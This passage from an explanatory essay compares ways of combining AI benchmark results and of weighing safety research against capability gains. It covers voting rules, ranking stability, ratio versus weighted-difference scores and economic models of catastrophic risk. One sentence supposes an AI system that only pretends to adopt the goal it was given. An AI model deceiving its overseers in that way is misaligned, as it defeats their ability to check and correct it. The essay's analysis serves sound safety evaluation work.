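A ranking can be consistent without being balanced. In the middle row, the two accuracy metrics nearly always agree, so they outvote efficiency. If a benchmark had three similar capability tests and two safety tests, majority voting would favor a system that led on all three capability tests, even if its lead was tiny and it did far worse on safety.

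None of the six metrics measures safety. Of the 83 sets, 60 contained only three to five models, and single-peakedness was less common in larger sets, so leaderboards with dozens of models would probably show it less often.

### Re-ranking two leaderboards

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) tested how much the method of combining results matters by applying eight voting rules to leaderboards including GLUE, a set of language tasks, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Two of the rules produced a different winner than averaging did on GLUE, and seven gave a different result on SuperGLUE. The human baseline ranked 15th on GLUE by average score but second under two of the rules, because people did best on several tasks.

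They also measured how often adding a new system changed the order of two systems already ranked. In each of 50 runs, they started with two random GLUE systems and added others one at a time. The order never changed when they ranked systems by average score, but it changed about eight times per run under the Borda count and about three times under Copeland's rule, which ranks systems by pairwise wins minus losses.

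For each system, Rofin and colleagues also looked for task weights that would let it beat or tie every other system in pairwise votes. On SuperGLUE, they found such weights for 10 of the 22 systems. T5, for example, needed half the weight on each of two measures and none on the rest. The other 12 systems can be ruled out because they can't win under this rule at any weights. But someone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can easily make any of those 10 win.

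### Diverse tests make rankings less stable

If every test were a copy of the same one, the overall ranking would be perfectly stable, but the extra tests would add nothing. Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off. Their diversity score is 0 if all tests rank the models in the same order and close to 1 if the orders are unrelated. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the changes that most disturbed the overall ranking without changing any individual test's ranking.

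For benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers in a test with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, the expected gap between any two models on that test shrinks to α times its original size. This has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the test's weight by α, so the experiment amounts to a search for the weights that change the ranking most.

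| Benchmark | Tests | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed. Including two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tests and one with random scores, probably raised that figure. For benchmarks that combine ranks, where the change was adding weaker models to a list of the top 20 percent, the correlation was 0.61.

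The figures in the table are worst cases, because the search could make one test's weight 100 or more times another's, which few evaluators would consider. But on the Open LLM Leaderboard, even weights that differed by at most a factor of two could reverse 13 percent of the pairs and move one model about 45 places.

A benchmark that combines capability and safety will often be diverse, since the two can conflict. Removing the safety tests that disagree most with the capability tests would make the ranking more stable, but the evaluator may learn the most about safety from those tests.

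### Near-duplicate tests

If a capability score averages two tests and someone adds a near copy of the first, the ability that the first test measures rises from half of the score to two-thirds. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) propose in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that near-duplicates share weight instead.

In this method, the evaluator first decides how far apart the tests are and places them as points in a space. Each test is the centre of a ball of a chosen radius. Every point inside the balls carries the same weight, which is split equally between the tests whose balls cover it. A test's final weight is its share of the total.

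Suppose a mathematics test is at 0 on a line, a coding test is at 10, and the radius is 1. Each gets half the weight. Adding a second mathematics test at 0.1 leaves coding with 49 percent and gives each mathematics test 26 percent. If all three tests were weighted equally, coding would drop to 33 percent. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that every test keeps some weight, that small changes to the tests cause only small changes in the weights, and that adding a near copy of a test hardly changes the weights of distant tests.

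The evaluator still has to choose the radius and the distance measure. If the radius is too small, the method treats near copies as unrelated tests. If it is too large, every ball covers almost the same area and the weights become nearly equal again. A distance based on how similarly tests rank models would also put a truthfulness test close to a knowledge test if both mostly track capability. Applying the method separately within the capability score and the safety score is safer, because the number of distinct tests of each kind then doesn't determine w.

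Results also overlap less across individual tasks than across whole benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 AI agent systems on a large collection of benchmarks. A single factor explains 67.1 percent of the variance in benchmark scores but only 32.0 percent of the variance in the 5,896 individual tasks. Two benchmarks can therefore rank systems similarly even when many of their tasks rank them differently.

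### Checking the weights

The simplest check is to recalculate the ranking with several plausible sets of weights and report any reversals, as Qin and colleagues recommend. A more thorough check is to draw many sets of weights at random and report how often each candidate comes first. If task success keeps half the total weight and the four governance weights are drawn uniformly at random, the governed planner beats the SayCan-style one in 58 percent of draws. On the governance score alone, it wins in more than 99.99 percent of draws.

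How often each candidate comes first depends on the range of weights. In the worked example, if w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, D comes first 40 percent of the time, A 33 percent and B 27 percent. If w is between 0.35 and 0.59, B always comes first. The evaluator should therefore choose the range before seeing the results and publish it with them.

### Dropping and duplicating tests

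An evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on the choice of tests by dropping each test in turn, then counting each one twice. The next table does this for the governance sub-scores, with equal weights on those used and w = 0.5. It shows the governed planner's lead in hundredths of a point. With all four sub-scores, that lead is 1.0. A minus sign means the SayCan-style planner scores higher.

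| Sub-score | Lead if dropped | Lead if counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Recovery | 4.8 | −1.2 |
| Upgrades | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Accountability | −3.1 | 3.6 |

Half of the changes reverse the result. Counting recovery twice reverses it even though the planners' recovery scores are almost the same. The double counting brings their governance scores closer together, so governance offsets less of the difference in task success. Adding safety tests that every candidate passes would have the same effect as adding easy questions to a single test.

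### Comparing the margin with sampling error

A different set of questions or scenarios might have produced a different winner. To check this, an evaluator can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the winning margin, which is roughly the margin plus or minus two standard errors. If the interval includes zero, the data don't clearly separate the candidates. When both candidates took the same test, the calculation should use the difference between their scores on each question, because separate intervals for each candidate ignore that some questions are hard for everyone.

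The governed planner completed 87 of the 125 tasks and the SayCan-style planner completed 112. Sampling error in task success alone gives the combined margin a standard error of about 1.7 hundredths, which is larger than the lead of 1.0 hundredths. Errors in task success and governance could partly cancel, since refusing a forbidden action can lower one score and raise the other. A full check would therefore resample whole scenarios and recalculate both scores each time.

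Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions in this way and recalculated accuracy, running time and answer length. Among the cases where majority voting had given a consistent ranking, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 percent of resamples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6 percent. Changes further down the ranking don't matter to an evaluator who only needs to know the winner.

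Passing this check doesn't show whether the weights are right. Qin and colleagues found statistically significant differences in governance score between all six pairs of planners, but testing more scenarios wouldn't determine how much weight governance should get relative to task success.

### When there is no single winner to report

Instability in a ranking is harmless if it can't change which candidate is chosen. A candidate that beats the others on every test ranks first under any positive weights. The governed planner comes close to this on governance, where it trails the SayCan-style planner only on recovery, by 0.003. It would lose on the governance score only if recovery had more than 97 percent of the weight. A wide lead is also reassuring if it holds under every plausible set of weights and is several times its standard error.

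Systems with nearly equal totals can still perform very differently. The totals for planners B and D differ by about 0.01, but one completes a fifth more of all the tasks and the other is far more likely to accept a human override. If the ranking depends on which reasonable weights are used, there is no overall winner to report.

Even if the full ranking contains a cycle, the evaluator may still be able to narrow the choice. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other in majority votes. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a consistent full ranking and another 21 gave a clear winner but no such ranking. Of the other 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

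Another option is to publish a partial ranking, which leaves two candidates unordered when the measures conflict. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) did this for three methods of training neural networks, judged on speed and performance across eight problems. They also measured how typical each problem's partial ranking was. The least typical came from training an older kind of language model on *War and Peace*, where the most basic method beat two refinements of it. An average over the eight problems could have hidden that result.

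## Should research be judged by the ratio of safety to capability progress, or by a weighted difference?

So far, a higher capability score has mostly counted in a candidate's favour. Published research is harder to judge because anyone can build on it. A paper that makes future AI systems safer may also help a careless developer build a more powerful one sooner, so people who worry about this count the capability gain c against the paper.

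One way to do this is to divide the safety gain by the capability gain. Another is to subtract a multiple of the capability gain:

ratio = s/c

difference = s − Xc

X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of capability progress. The weighted difference is the weighted sum with the sign of the capability term reversed, so X = (1 − w)/w, and w = 0.5 gives X = 1.

### Improving the balance

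Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to improve the safety-capabilities ratio, and advise more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capability at all. They give no formula for the ratio, and their main example is closer to a difference. They plot image models' accuracy on ImageNet against their skill at detecting anomalies, then check whether a new method detects anomalies better than models with the same accuracy normally do. The difference between the two is the residual s − ρc described earlier, with the slope of the trend in place of X.

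Measuring both gains also helps with arguments about whether a technique is safety or capability research. RLHF is both, though it makes models follow instructions well enough to sell and probably does much less to keep a superhuman system under control. Critics can accept that RLHF has some safety value and still object that its ratio of safety to capability progress is too low.

The stricter advice, to avoid capability gains altogether, is harder to defend. Suppose a unit of safety takes about as much labour to discover as a unit of capability. A project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability fails this rule, while one that yields only 1 unit of safety passes. The weighted difference, safety minus X times capability, is higher for the first project whenever X is below 9.

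The next table compares four invented projects.

| Project | s | c | Ratio | Difference at X = 0.1 | X = 1 | X = 6 | X = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9 | 4 | −10 |
| H | 30 | 6 | 5 | 29.4 | 24 | −6 | −90 |
| J | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | −8 | −53 | −179 |

The ratio always ranks them in the order F, G, H, J. The difference ranks H first when X is below 4, G first when X is between 4 and 9, and F first when X is above 9.

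A project's ratio is the value of X at which its difference is zero, meaning the project is no better or worse than doing nothing. This makes the ratio useful when people disagree about X. Someone who sets X at 3 would support both G and H, while someone who sets it at 7 would support only G. But the ratio doesn't depend on a project's size, so it can't show which of two worthwhile projects does more good.

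This matters most when a funder judges a whole organisation. A lab that has finished G has a ratio of 10. If it adds H, its totals become 40 units of safety and 7 of capability, and its ratio falls to 5.7. At X = 1, H is worth more than twice as much as G, yet a lab that wanted to protect its ratio would turn H down. (Ranking by ratio does make sense for a funder who has a fixed limit on total capability progress and can do more of whichever project is best.)

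### A model with two thresholds

A simple model gives X a meaning. Suppose developers will build a transformative AI system once the world has produced C more units of capability research. The system will be safe if the world has produced S more units of safety research by then, and disastrous otherwise. Other researchers produce R units of safety research for every unit of capability research.

Without a new paper, the world will have RC units of safety research when the system arrives. A paper that contributes c units of capability leaves only C − c for everyone else to produce. While producing them, they also produce R(C − c) units of safety, and the paper itself adds s. The new total is

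s + R(C − c) = RC + (s − Rc)

The paper therefore changes the amount of safety research available on arrival by s − Rc. It helps when s − Rc is positive, that is, when s/c is greater than R.

For example, let C = 100 and R = 0.1, so the world would end up with 10 units of safety. If a paper contributes s = 1 and c = 5, others produce the remaining 95 units of capability and add 9.5 units of safety, which brings total safety to 10.5. The paper's ratio, s/c, is 0.2, which is above R, and its weighted difference, s − Rc, is 0.5.

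The ratio and the difference give the same answer on whether to publish. To rank papers, we also need the size of the difference. This paper changes the outcome only if S lies between 10 and 10.5. If all values of S near 10 are about equally likely, a paper with twice the difference has twice the chance of preventing a disaster. In this model, the right score is the difference with X = R.

The result oddly implies that when the world does less safety research, R is smaller, and a safety paper can cause more capability progress and still help. The model counts only one harm from an earlier arrival, the loss of safety research that others would have done in that time. If they were doing hardly any, little is lost. Anyone who thinks extra time has other uses, such as passing laws, should choose a larger X.

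The value of R should also be the one for the last stretch before arrival, since that is the time the paper removes. Safety work may well grow as the danger becomes more obvious, which could raise R. Project J, with a ratio of 0.11, helps slightly if R is 0.1 but does clear harm if R has risen to 0.5 by the end.

### The current ratio or the required one?

Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), compare a project with a different number. They divide the safety research still needed by the capability research still needed, S/C in the notation above, and call the result the friendliness ratio. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI with values that people would favour.)

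If 2,000 units of safety research and 20 of capability research remain, the required ratio of safety to capability progress is 100. By this standard, a paper with 20 units of safety and 1 of capability makes the problem worse, because it leaves 1,980 units of safety and 19 of capability, and everyone else then has to achieve a ratio of about 104.

But suppose everyone else produces one unit of safety for each unit of capability. The same paper then raises the amount of safety research on arrival by 20 − 1 = 19 units. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because they assume different kinds of uncertainty. A paper's ratio of safety to capability should exceed R if we know how much safety research others will do but not how much is enough, and S/C if we know how much is enough but not how much others will do.

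Allowing for luck in future research gives a cut-off between these two. Suppose the amount of safety research varies at random, so that a longer time before arrival leaves more room for surprises. A paper with exactly the world's average ratio of safety to capability progress doesn't change the expected total of safety research, but it shortens the time before arrival. If the world is heading for failure, success depends on a lucky surprise, so the paper does harm by making one less likely.

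For example, suppose again that C = 100 and R = 0.1, and that S = 15, so the expected shortfall is 5 units. If the final total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of success is 16 percent. A paper with 19 units of capability and 1.9 of safety leaves the expected shortfall at 5 but cuts the standard deviation to 4.5, so the chance of success falls to 13 percent.

| What is uncertain | A small paper helps if s/c is above | In the example |
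|---|---|---|
| How much research is needed | R | 0.100 |
| Luck in future research | halfway between R and S/C | 0.125 |
| The world's long-run ratio | S/C | 0.150 |

If the world is on course to succeed, surprises are more likely to hurt than help, and the three cut-offs come in the opposite order.

All three kinds of uncertainty are real, so the right cut-off is probably somewhere between the current ratio and the required one. The exact cut-off matters little if those ratios are 0.1 and 0.15, but if they are 1 and 100, it determines whether most safety research is worth publishing.

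Gooen and Shovelain also ask what a group would have to do to guarantee a safe outcome, and their answer is a weighted difference with a minimum. Suppose the required ratio of safety to capability is 10, and everyone outside the group produces 20 units of capability and 5 of safety a year. The group then has to produce more than 10 × 20 − 5 = 195 units of safety a year, plus 10 for each unit of capability it leaks. A group that produced 50 units of safety and leaked 1 of capability would have a ratio of 50, but it would need more than 205 units of safety to guarantee a safe outcome.

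They point out that leaked research counts only if it reaches whoever builds the first general AI system, so safety groups could share risky results privately. Sharing privately lowers c, but it usually lowers s too, because fewer people can build on the work.

### Counting paths

Nobody has a good way to measure units of research. One substitute is to count paths, meaning results that other researchers extend or apply to real systems. Suppose someone studying the inner workings of language models discovers a pattern. One follow-up paper extends the finding and another uses it to predict a model's outputs, which makes two safety paths. A third paper uses the pattern to cut training time, and a fourth finds a way to produce the pattern faster, which makes two capability paths. The project's ratio of safety to capability paths is 2 to 2, or 1.

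Under the path-counting rule, a project is worth doing if it improves the whole field's ratio of safety paths to capability paths. If the field has 100 safety paths and 1,000 capability paths, a project that adds 1 safety path and 9 capability paths qualifies, because it raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.1001. The rule here rejects only projects that add at least ten capability paths for each safety path, and hardly any safety research is likely to do that.

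This amounts to using R as the cut-off and estimating it from all past research, even though the last stretch before arrival is what matters. It also counts a minor extension and a major breakthrough as one path each. And a field could follow the rule but still not reach the required ratio in time. If that ratio is 0.15, a rise from 0.1 to 0.1001 barely helps.

### Repeated publication and the baseline

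The threshold model applies to one paper at a time. A team that publishes regularly also has to count the effect on its own future work. Suppose other researchers produce 10 units of capability and 1 of safety a year, and the team adds 2 units of safety a year with almost no capability. One year the team gets an unusual result with s = 1 and c = 5.

The result's ratio is 0.2, twice the rest of the world's, but publishing it brings the AI system's arrival forward by half a year. Half a unit of safety research from others and one unit from the team are then lost, so the net effect is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The team should have included its own output in R, which would then be 0.3. Leaving it out makes little difference for a single small team, but it does for a large lab or the safety field as a whole.

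The judgment can also depend on the baseline. A capability researcher who would otherwise produce 20 units of capability and no safety might agree to produce 1 unit of safety as well. Compared with not working at all, their ratio of safety to capability is 0.05, which is below R, but compared with what they would have done anyway, they add 1 unit of safety and no extra capability.

Adding units also assumes they are interchangeable. That is reasonable if safety consists of many separate problems and each paper solves a little of one. It fails if the value of one result depends on another. Suppose a researcher finds a complete method for giving an AI system the right goal, but the method can't detect a system that only pretends to have adopted it. The result adds nothing to capability, so its ratio is unlimited. It could still do harm if companies mistook it for a full solution and deployed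 powerful systems sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a similar objection, that safety work creates a false sense of security. They see this mainly as a risk to guard against later, since many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them.

### Research that can't be hurried

These models also assume that more researchers can make up for less time. Some alignment researchers think this assumption is the biggest mistake in arguments like "my work advances safety more than capability". Their example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.

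Suppose that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings AGI forward by two years would make it arrive before the 25-year pieces are finished, even if the project also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

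No value of X works well in this case. Setting X above 450 person-years per lost year would rule out the fatal project, but it would also rule out a project that completed 200 person-years and lost only half a year, which would be harmless here because 25.5 years would remain.

The cliff is sharp partly because the date is known exactly. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, losing two years lowers the chance of having at least 25 years from 62.5 to 57.5 percent. People can weigh that five-point drop against a benefit. The objection to a single safety term still holds, because finishing the divisible work early has no value if the slow work isn't finished in time.

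A better score would therefore treat behavioural and theoretical safety research separately. Research on how current models behave is fairly easy to divide among many people. Work on basic concepts is often slower, because one generation of researchers may have to find a better way to frame the problem before the next can solve it. On this view, a theoretical project could justify some capability progress, but a behavioural one usually couldn't.

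The strength of this argument depends on whether safety research needs such long chains of work. The 25-year figure is an illustrative guess. AI systems that can do conceptual research might shorten the chain, but they would probably speed up capability research too.

### How much does safety research speed up capability?

If safety research hardly affects capability, the choice between a ratio and a difference matters much less. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, as expecting that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". He also argues that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would have developed it anyway.

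Rough numbers make the first claim plausible. If the number of capability researchers grew by a tenth, progress might speed up by only about 3 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and computing power is also a limit. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so even if they made up a tenth of the field and completely ignored their work's side effects on capabilities, they might speed it up by less than 1 percent. These figures are guesses. If time matters only because it allows more safety research, advanced AI arriving 1 percent sooner would mean 1 percent less of it. A policy of avoiding capability gains would then do net harm if it made safety researchers more than 1 percent less productive.

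A small average can hide a few large cases. RLHF helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT drew competitors and billions of dollars into the field. Defenders of the research blame the public launch, pointing out that Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier and used it for research without publicity. The distinction is fair, but researchers rarely control what their employer releases, so their estimates of c should include the chance that the company turns their work into a product.

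*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects Christiano's argument, maintaining that the downsides of advancing capability are much larger than they appear and that a merely plausible case for doing so isn't enough. This standard is sensible for people who deliberately build more capable systems to study them, since their c is large and they could often wait for someone else to build them. It seems too strict for research that advances capability only slightly, as a side effect.

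Whether others would have made the same discovery matters for estimating c. If they would have published it a year later, the paper's effect on capability is a year's head start. The same discount applies to the safety gain, though researchers may be less eager to mention that. Researchers are also judging their own work, so they can easily settle for a project whose ratio is just good enough to defend. Those who have many ideas and aren't too attached to any of them are more likely to end up with a good one.

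People also disagree about what belongs in c. Making AI systems more honest or reliable makes them easier to sell, which may attract investment even if they reason no better. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count only gains in general performance. Someone who also counts commercial appeal will assign a positive c to many projects that Hendrycks and Mazeika would score at zero.

### When the denominator is close to zero

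Ratios work worst for projects with almost no effect on capability, which are the projects cautious researchers want. If the safety gain s is 1, a capability gain of 0.1 gives a ratio of 10, and a gain of 0.01 gives a ratio of 100. With a weight of X = 1, the differences are 0.90 and 0.99, which better reflects how similar the two projects are.

If a project improves safety but slightly lowers capability, its ratio is negative. This can happen with real safety research, since training image models to resist deliberately misleading inputs often makes them less accurate on ordinary images. Someone who counts capability gains against a project should welcome both effects, but ranking by ratio would put the project last.

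Uncertain ratios are also easy to average wrongly. Suppose a project will certainly yield one unit of safety, and is equally likely to yield 0.1 or 1.9 units of capability. The possible ratios are 10 and 0.53, which average 5.3. At X = 2, that average makes the project look worthwhile. But its expected capability gain is 1, so its expected difference is 1 − 2 = −1. To get the right answer from a ratio, an evaluator has to average each gain separately before dividing.

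The same difficulties affect systems that improve themselves. Sahoo and colleagues define a Capability Alignment Ratio for each cycle of improvement:

CAR = (Q_t − Q_0) / GDI_t

Q_0 and Q_t are the output's quality at the start and after cycle t. GDI is the Goal Drift Index, which combines changes in the output's meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution since the start. This ratio treats capability as the benefit and drift as the downside, so capability is in the numerator, where Hendrycks and Mazeika put safety.

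Dividing their average quality gains by their average drift doesn't reproduce the ratios they report.

| Task | Quality gain | Drift | Gain divided by drift | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.123 | 0.320 | 0.38 | 0.671 |
| Mathematics | 0.116 | 0.330 | 0.35 | 0.675 |
| Truthfulness | 0.026 | 0.354 | 0.07 | 0.599 |

Truthfulness improved about a fifth as much as code and drifted slightly more, yet its reported ratio is nearly as high. Averaging many ratios can give a different result from dividing the averages, but this probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. The separate figures for quality and drift are safer to rely on.

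Sahoo and colleagues also report that the ratio starts close to 1 and falls to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle. They conclude that early improvements cause less drift than later ones. That may be true, but a ratio can also start high because little drift has built up yet.

They suggest deciding whether to continue by dividing the latest change in quality by the latest change in drift. A large result favours another cycle, and a small or negative one favours stopping or going back. The next table applies this rule to four invented cycles and compares it with subtracting drift from quality, which gives equal weight to a unit of each.

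| Change in quality | Change in drift | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | −0.01 | −2 | +0.03 |
| +0.02 | +0.01 | 2 | +0.01 |
| −0.02 | −0.01 | 2 | −0.01 |
| −0.02 | +0.01 | −2 | −0.03 |

The best cycle, with higher quality and less drift, gets the same ratio as the worst. A developer who followed the rule literally would reverse the best cycle but continue after the third, in which quality fell.

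They recommend smoothing the figures over several cycles and adding a small constant to the denominator when drift is near zero. The constant prevents division by zero, but the result can depend heavily on its size. For a quality gain of 0.01 and a drift of 0.001, adding 0.001 to the denominator gives a ratio of 5, while adding 0.01 gives 0.9. Neither remedy helps distinguish a good negative ratio from a bad one.

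A weighted difference avoids these problems but requires a defensible value of X, which researchers have tried to calculate with economic models of AI risk. An evaluator who lacks one can report s and c separately, and also give the ratio as a break-even rate when both gains are clearly above zero.

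## Can a model of consequences supply the weight?

In the threshold model of publication, the weight came from assumptions about how much research other people do. Models of growth and catastrophe also assign a value to the outcomes. If such a model gives a value V(c, s) for every combination of capability and safety, an evaluator can calculate the weights from it instead of choosing them.

### Weights as slopes

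Suppose V is smooth, so it has no jumps or sharp corners. For small gains c and s from the current position,

change in V ≈ V_c × c + V_s × s

V_c is the slope of V in capability, meaning how much V rises per point of capability if safety stays the same. V_s is the slope in safety. When both slopes are positive, this ranks candidates as a weighted sum does, with an exchange rate of V_s/V_c. So someone with complicated values can still use a weighted sum to choose between small changes.

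But the slopes depend on the current position, so a developer has to recalculate w for next year's model. The step between two releases may also be too large for either model's w to apply across it.

### The simplest case

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, and let B be the value of AI's benefits if there isn't one. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value is

V = (1 − p)B

When p is 10 percent, cutting it by one percentage point raises V from 0.90B to 0.91B, as would a rise in B of about 1.1 percent. When p is 50 percent, the same cut raises V as much as a 2 percent rise in B. In general, a one-point cut raises V as much as a rise in B of 1/(1 − p) percent.

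Capability may raise p as well as B. The last column of the table shows how V changes if a capability gain adds 1 percent to B and half a percentage point to p.

| p | Rise in B worth as much as a one-point cut in p | Effect of the capability gain on V |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | +0.4% |
| 50% | 2% | about 0 |
| 75% | 4% | −1% |
| 90% | 10% | −4% |

The same gain is worth having when p is 10 percent and harmful when p is 75 percent, so whether capability should count for or against a candidate can depend on how dangerous the situation already is.

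The slopes are inaccurate when both quantities change a lot. Suppose p is 50 percent, and a proposal would cut it by 10 percentage points but also cut B by 18 percent. The slopes value the first change at +20 percent and the second at −18 percent, so the proposal appears to raise V by 2 percent. In fact V falls from 0.50B to 0.60 × 0.82B, or 0.492B.

The value of a catastrophe matters too. If a catastrophe is as bad as B is good, cutting p from 10 to 9 percent is worth a 2.2 percent rise in B, twice as much as if a catastrophe is worth zero. B also has to be in units where twice the number is twice as good. Income isn't like that, because an extra dollar means less to people who are already rich.

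### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023) calculates how much this matters in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to continue, and if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

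The exchange rate comes from the value people place on their own lives. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. A one-percentage-point rise in extinction risk is then as bad as losing about 6 percent of consumption. The simple formula gives only 1 percent when p is near zero. The figures differ because 1 percent more consumption makes a life only about a sixth of a percent better.

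If the risk is 1 percent a year, the first year of AI brings a gain equivalent to 10 percent of consumption and a loss equivalent to 6 percent, so society should go ahead. At 2 percent, the loss rises to 12 percent and society should stop at once.

How long to continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The table gives the best choices when the risk is 1 percent a year.

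| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In every row, society stops when a point of risk has become as bad as losing 10 percent of consumption, so someone who fixed the weight at today's value of 6 would never stop. Consumption has to rise 55-fold to move the exchange rate from 6 to 10 when γ is 1, but only 57 percent when γ is 2.

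In his second model, extinction is a one-time risk, and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is 35 percent when γ is about 1, 4.9 percent when it is 2, and 1.9 percent when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risks at 10 percent growth rise to 29 percent for γ = 2 and 26.5 percent for γ = 3. Extra years of life are in the same units as the lives at risk, so they don't lose value as people get richer. A capability point that leads to cures may therefore deserve much more weight than one that leads to cheaper goods, though a benchmark average counts both equally.

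*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers the related question of how much society should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI development. It finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the probability is 1 percent, which it takes to match the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. That is the same order of magnitude as Jones's 6 percent per point. The paper's baseline assumes that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year.

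### Prices that change during a takeoff

In Jones's model, society can only continue or stop. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI lab that can also move computing power between uses. The lab starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At this allocation, it takes 18 months to go from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and has a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI on the way.

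The model uses the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. If H is the sum of the hazard over time, the probability of catastrophe is p = 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to H = 1.39. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the hazard in every later month by the same proportion.

A shadow value is how much one more unit of something would improve the final result. The shadow value of safety knowledge equals the hazard still ahead, since a discovery that cuts all later hazard by 1 percent removes 1 percent of that amount. In Gan's full-speed scenario, this value is 1.39 at the start, about 1.04 after 15 months and zero at the end. The shadow value of a step in capability is what the step adds to later services, minus the danger of taking it. At the best allocation, moving a little computing power from one use to another does not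 improve the result.

A lab should favor safety research early and shift toward serving customers later, because early safety knowledge protects against more of the danger and customer services become more valuable as models improve and computing power grows. Under the baseline assumptions, the ratio of safety to customer computing power falls by at least 10 percent a month for as long as the lab can freely adjust both. When the computing power for safety comes from customers, the best of the detailed schedules that Gan tested starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and drops to 5 percent once capability is halfway to its endpoint. This schedule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, while a constant safety share that takes as much from customers lowers it to 58 percent.

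Earlier growth models reach the opposite conclusion about timing, because in them a richer society cares less about extra consumption and so spends more on safety. Gan's result assumes that services count equally at every date, that danger ends when the takeoff does, and that safety learning depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount. Whether the weight rises or falls over time therefore depends partly on a model's assumptions.

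The model also doesn't determine how much safety is worth in total. Its regulator minimises risk subject to a cap on the services customers lose, and someone has to choose the cap. If customers pay for a constant level of safety research, larger caps allow the following reductions in risk.

| Services lost, as a share of those during the takeoff | Risk of catastrophe | Average cost of each further point of risk removed |
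|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 58% | 0.7% of services |
| 34.5% | 41% | 1.4% of services |
| 69.1% | 31% | 3.6% of services |

A regulator who caps risk at 11.5 percent is treating a further one-point reduction as worth less than the services that would be lost. The cap therefore implies a weight on safety, just as a minimum safety score did when a Lagrange multiplier enforced it. The model shows which trades are available, but choosing among them still requires deciding how much safety is worth.

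### When nobody knows what safety research achieves

The figures above assume that a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this effect. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats it as unknown and asks what a regulator could still promise. The regulator could promise a limit of about 0.05 on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up.

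Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would be about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes about 5.8 halvings. If safety research works as well as assumed and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, so it can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2/30).

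One policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety. At 0.69 of the assumed productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the services they would have had over five years and receive nothing until month 30. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the assumed value, customers lose only 4.1 percent under another policy of the same kind.

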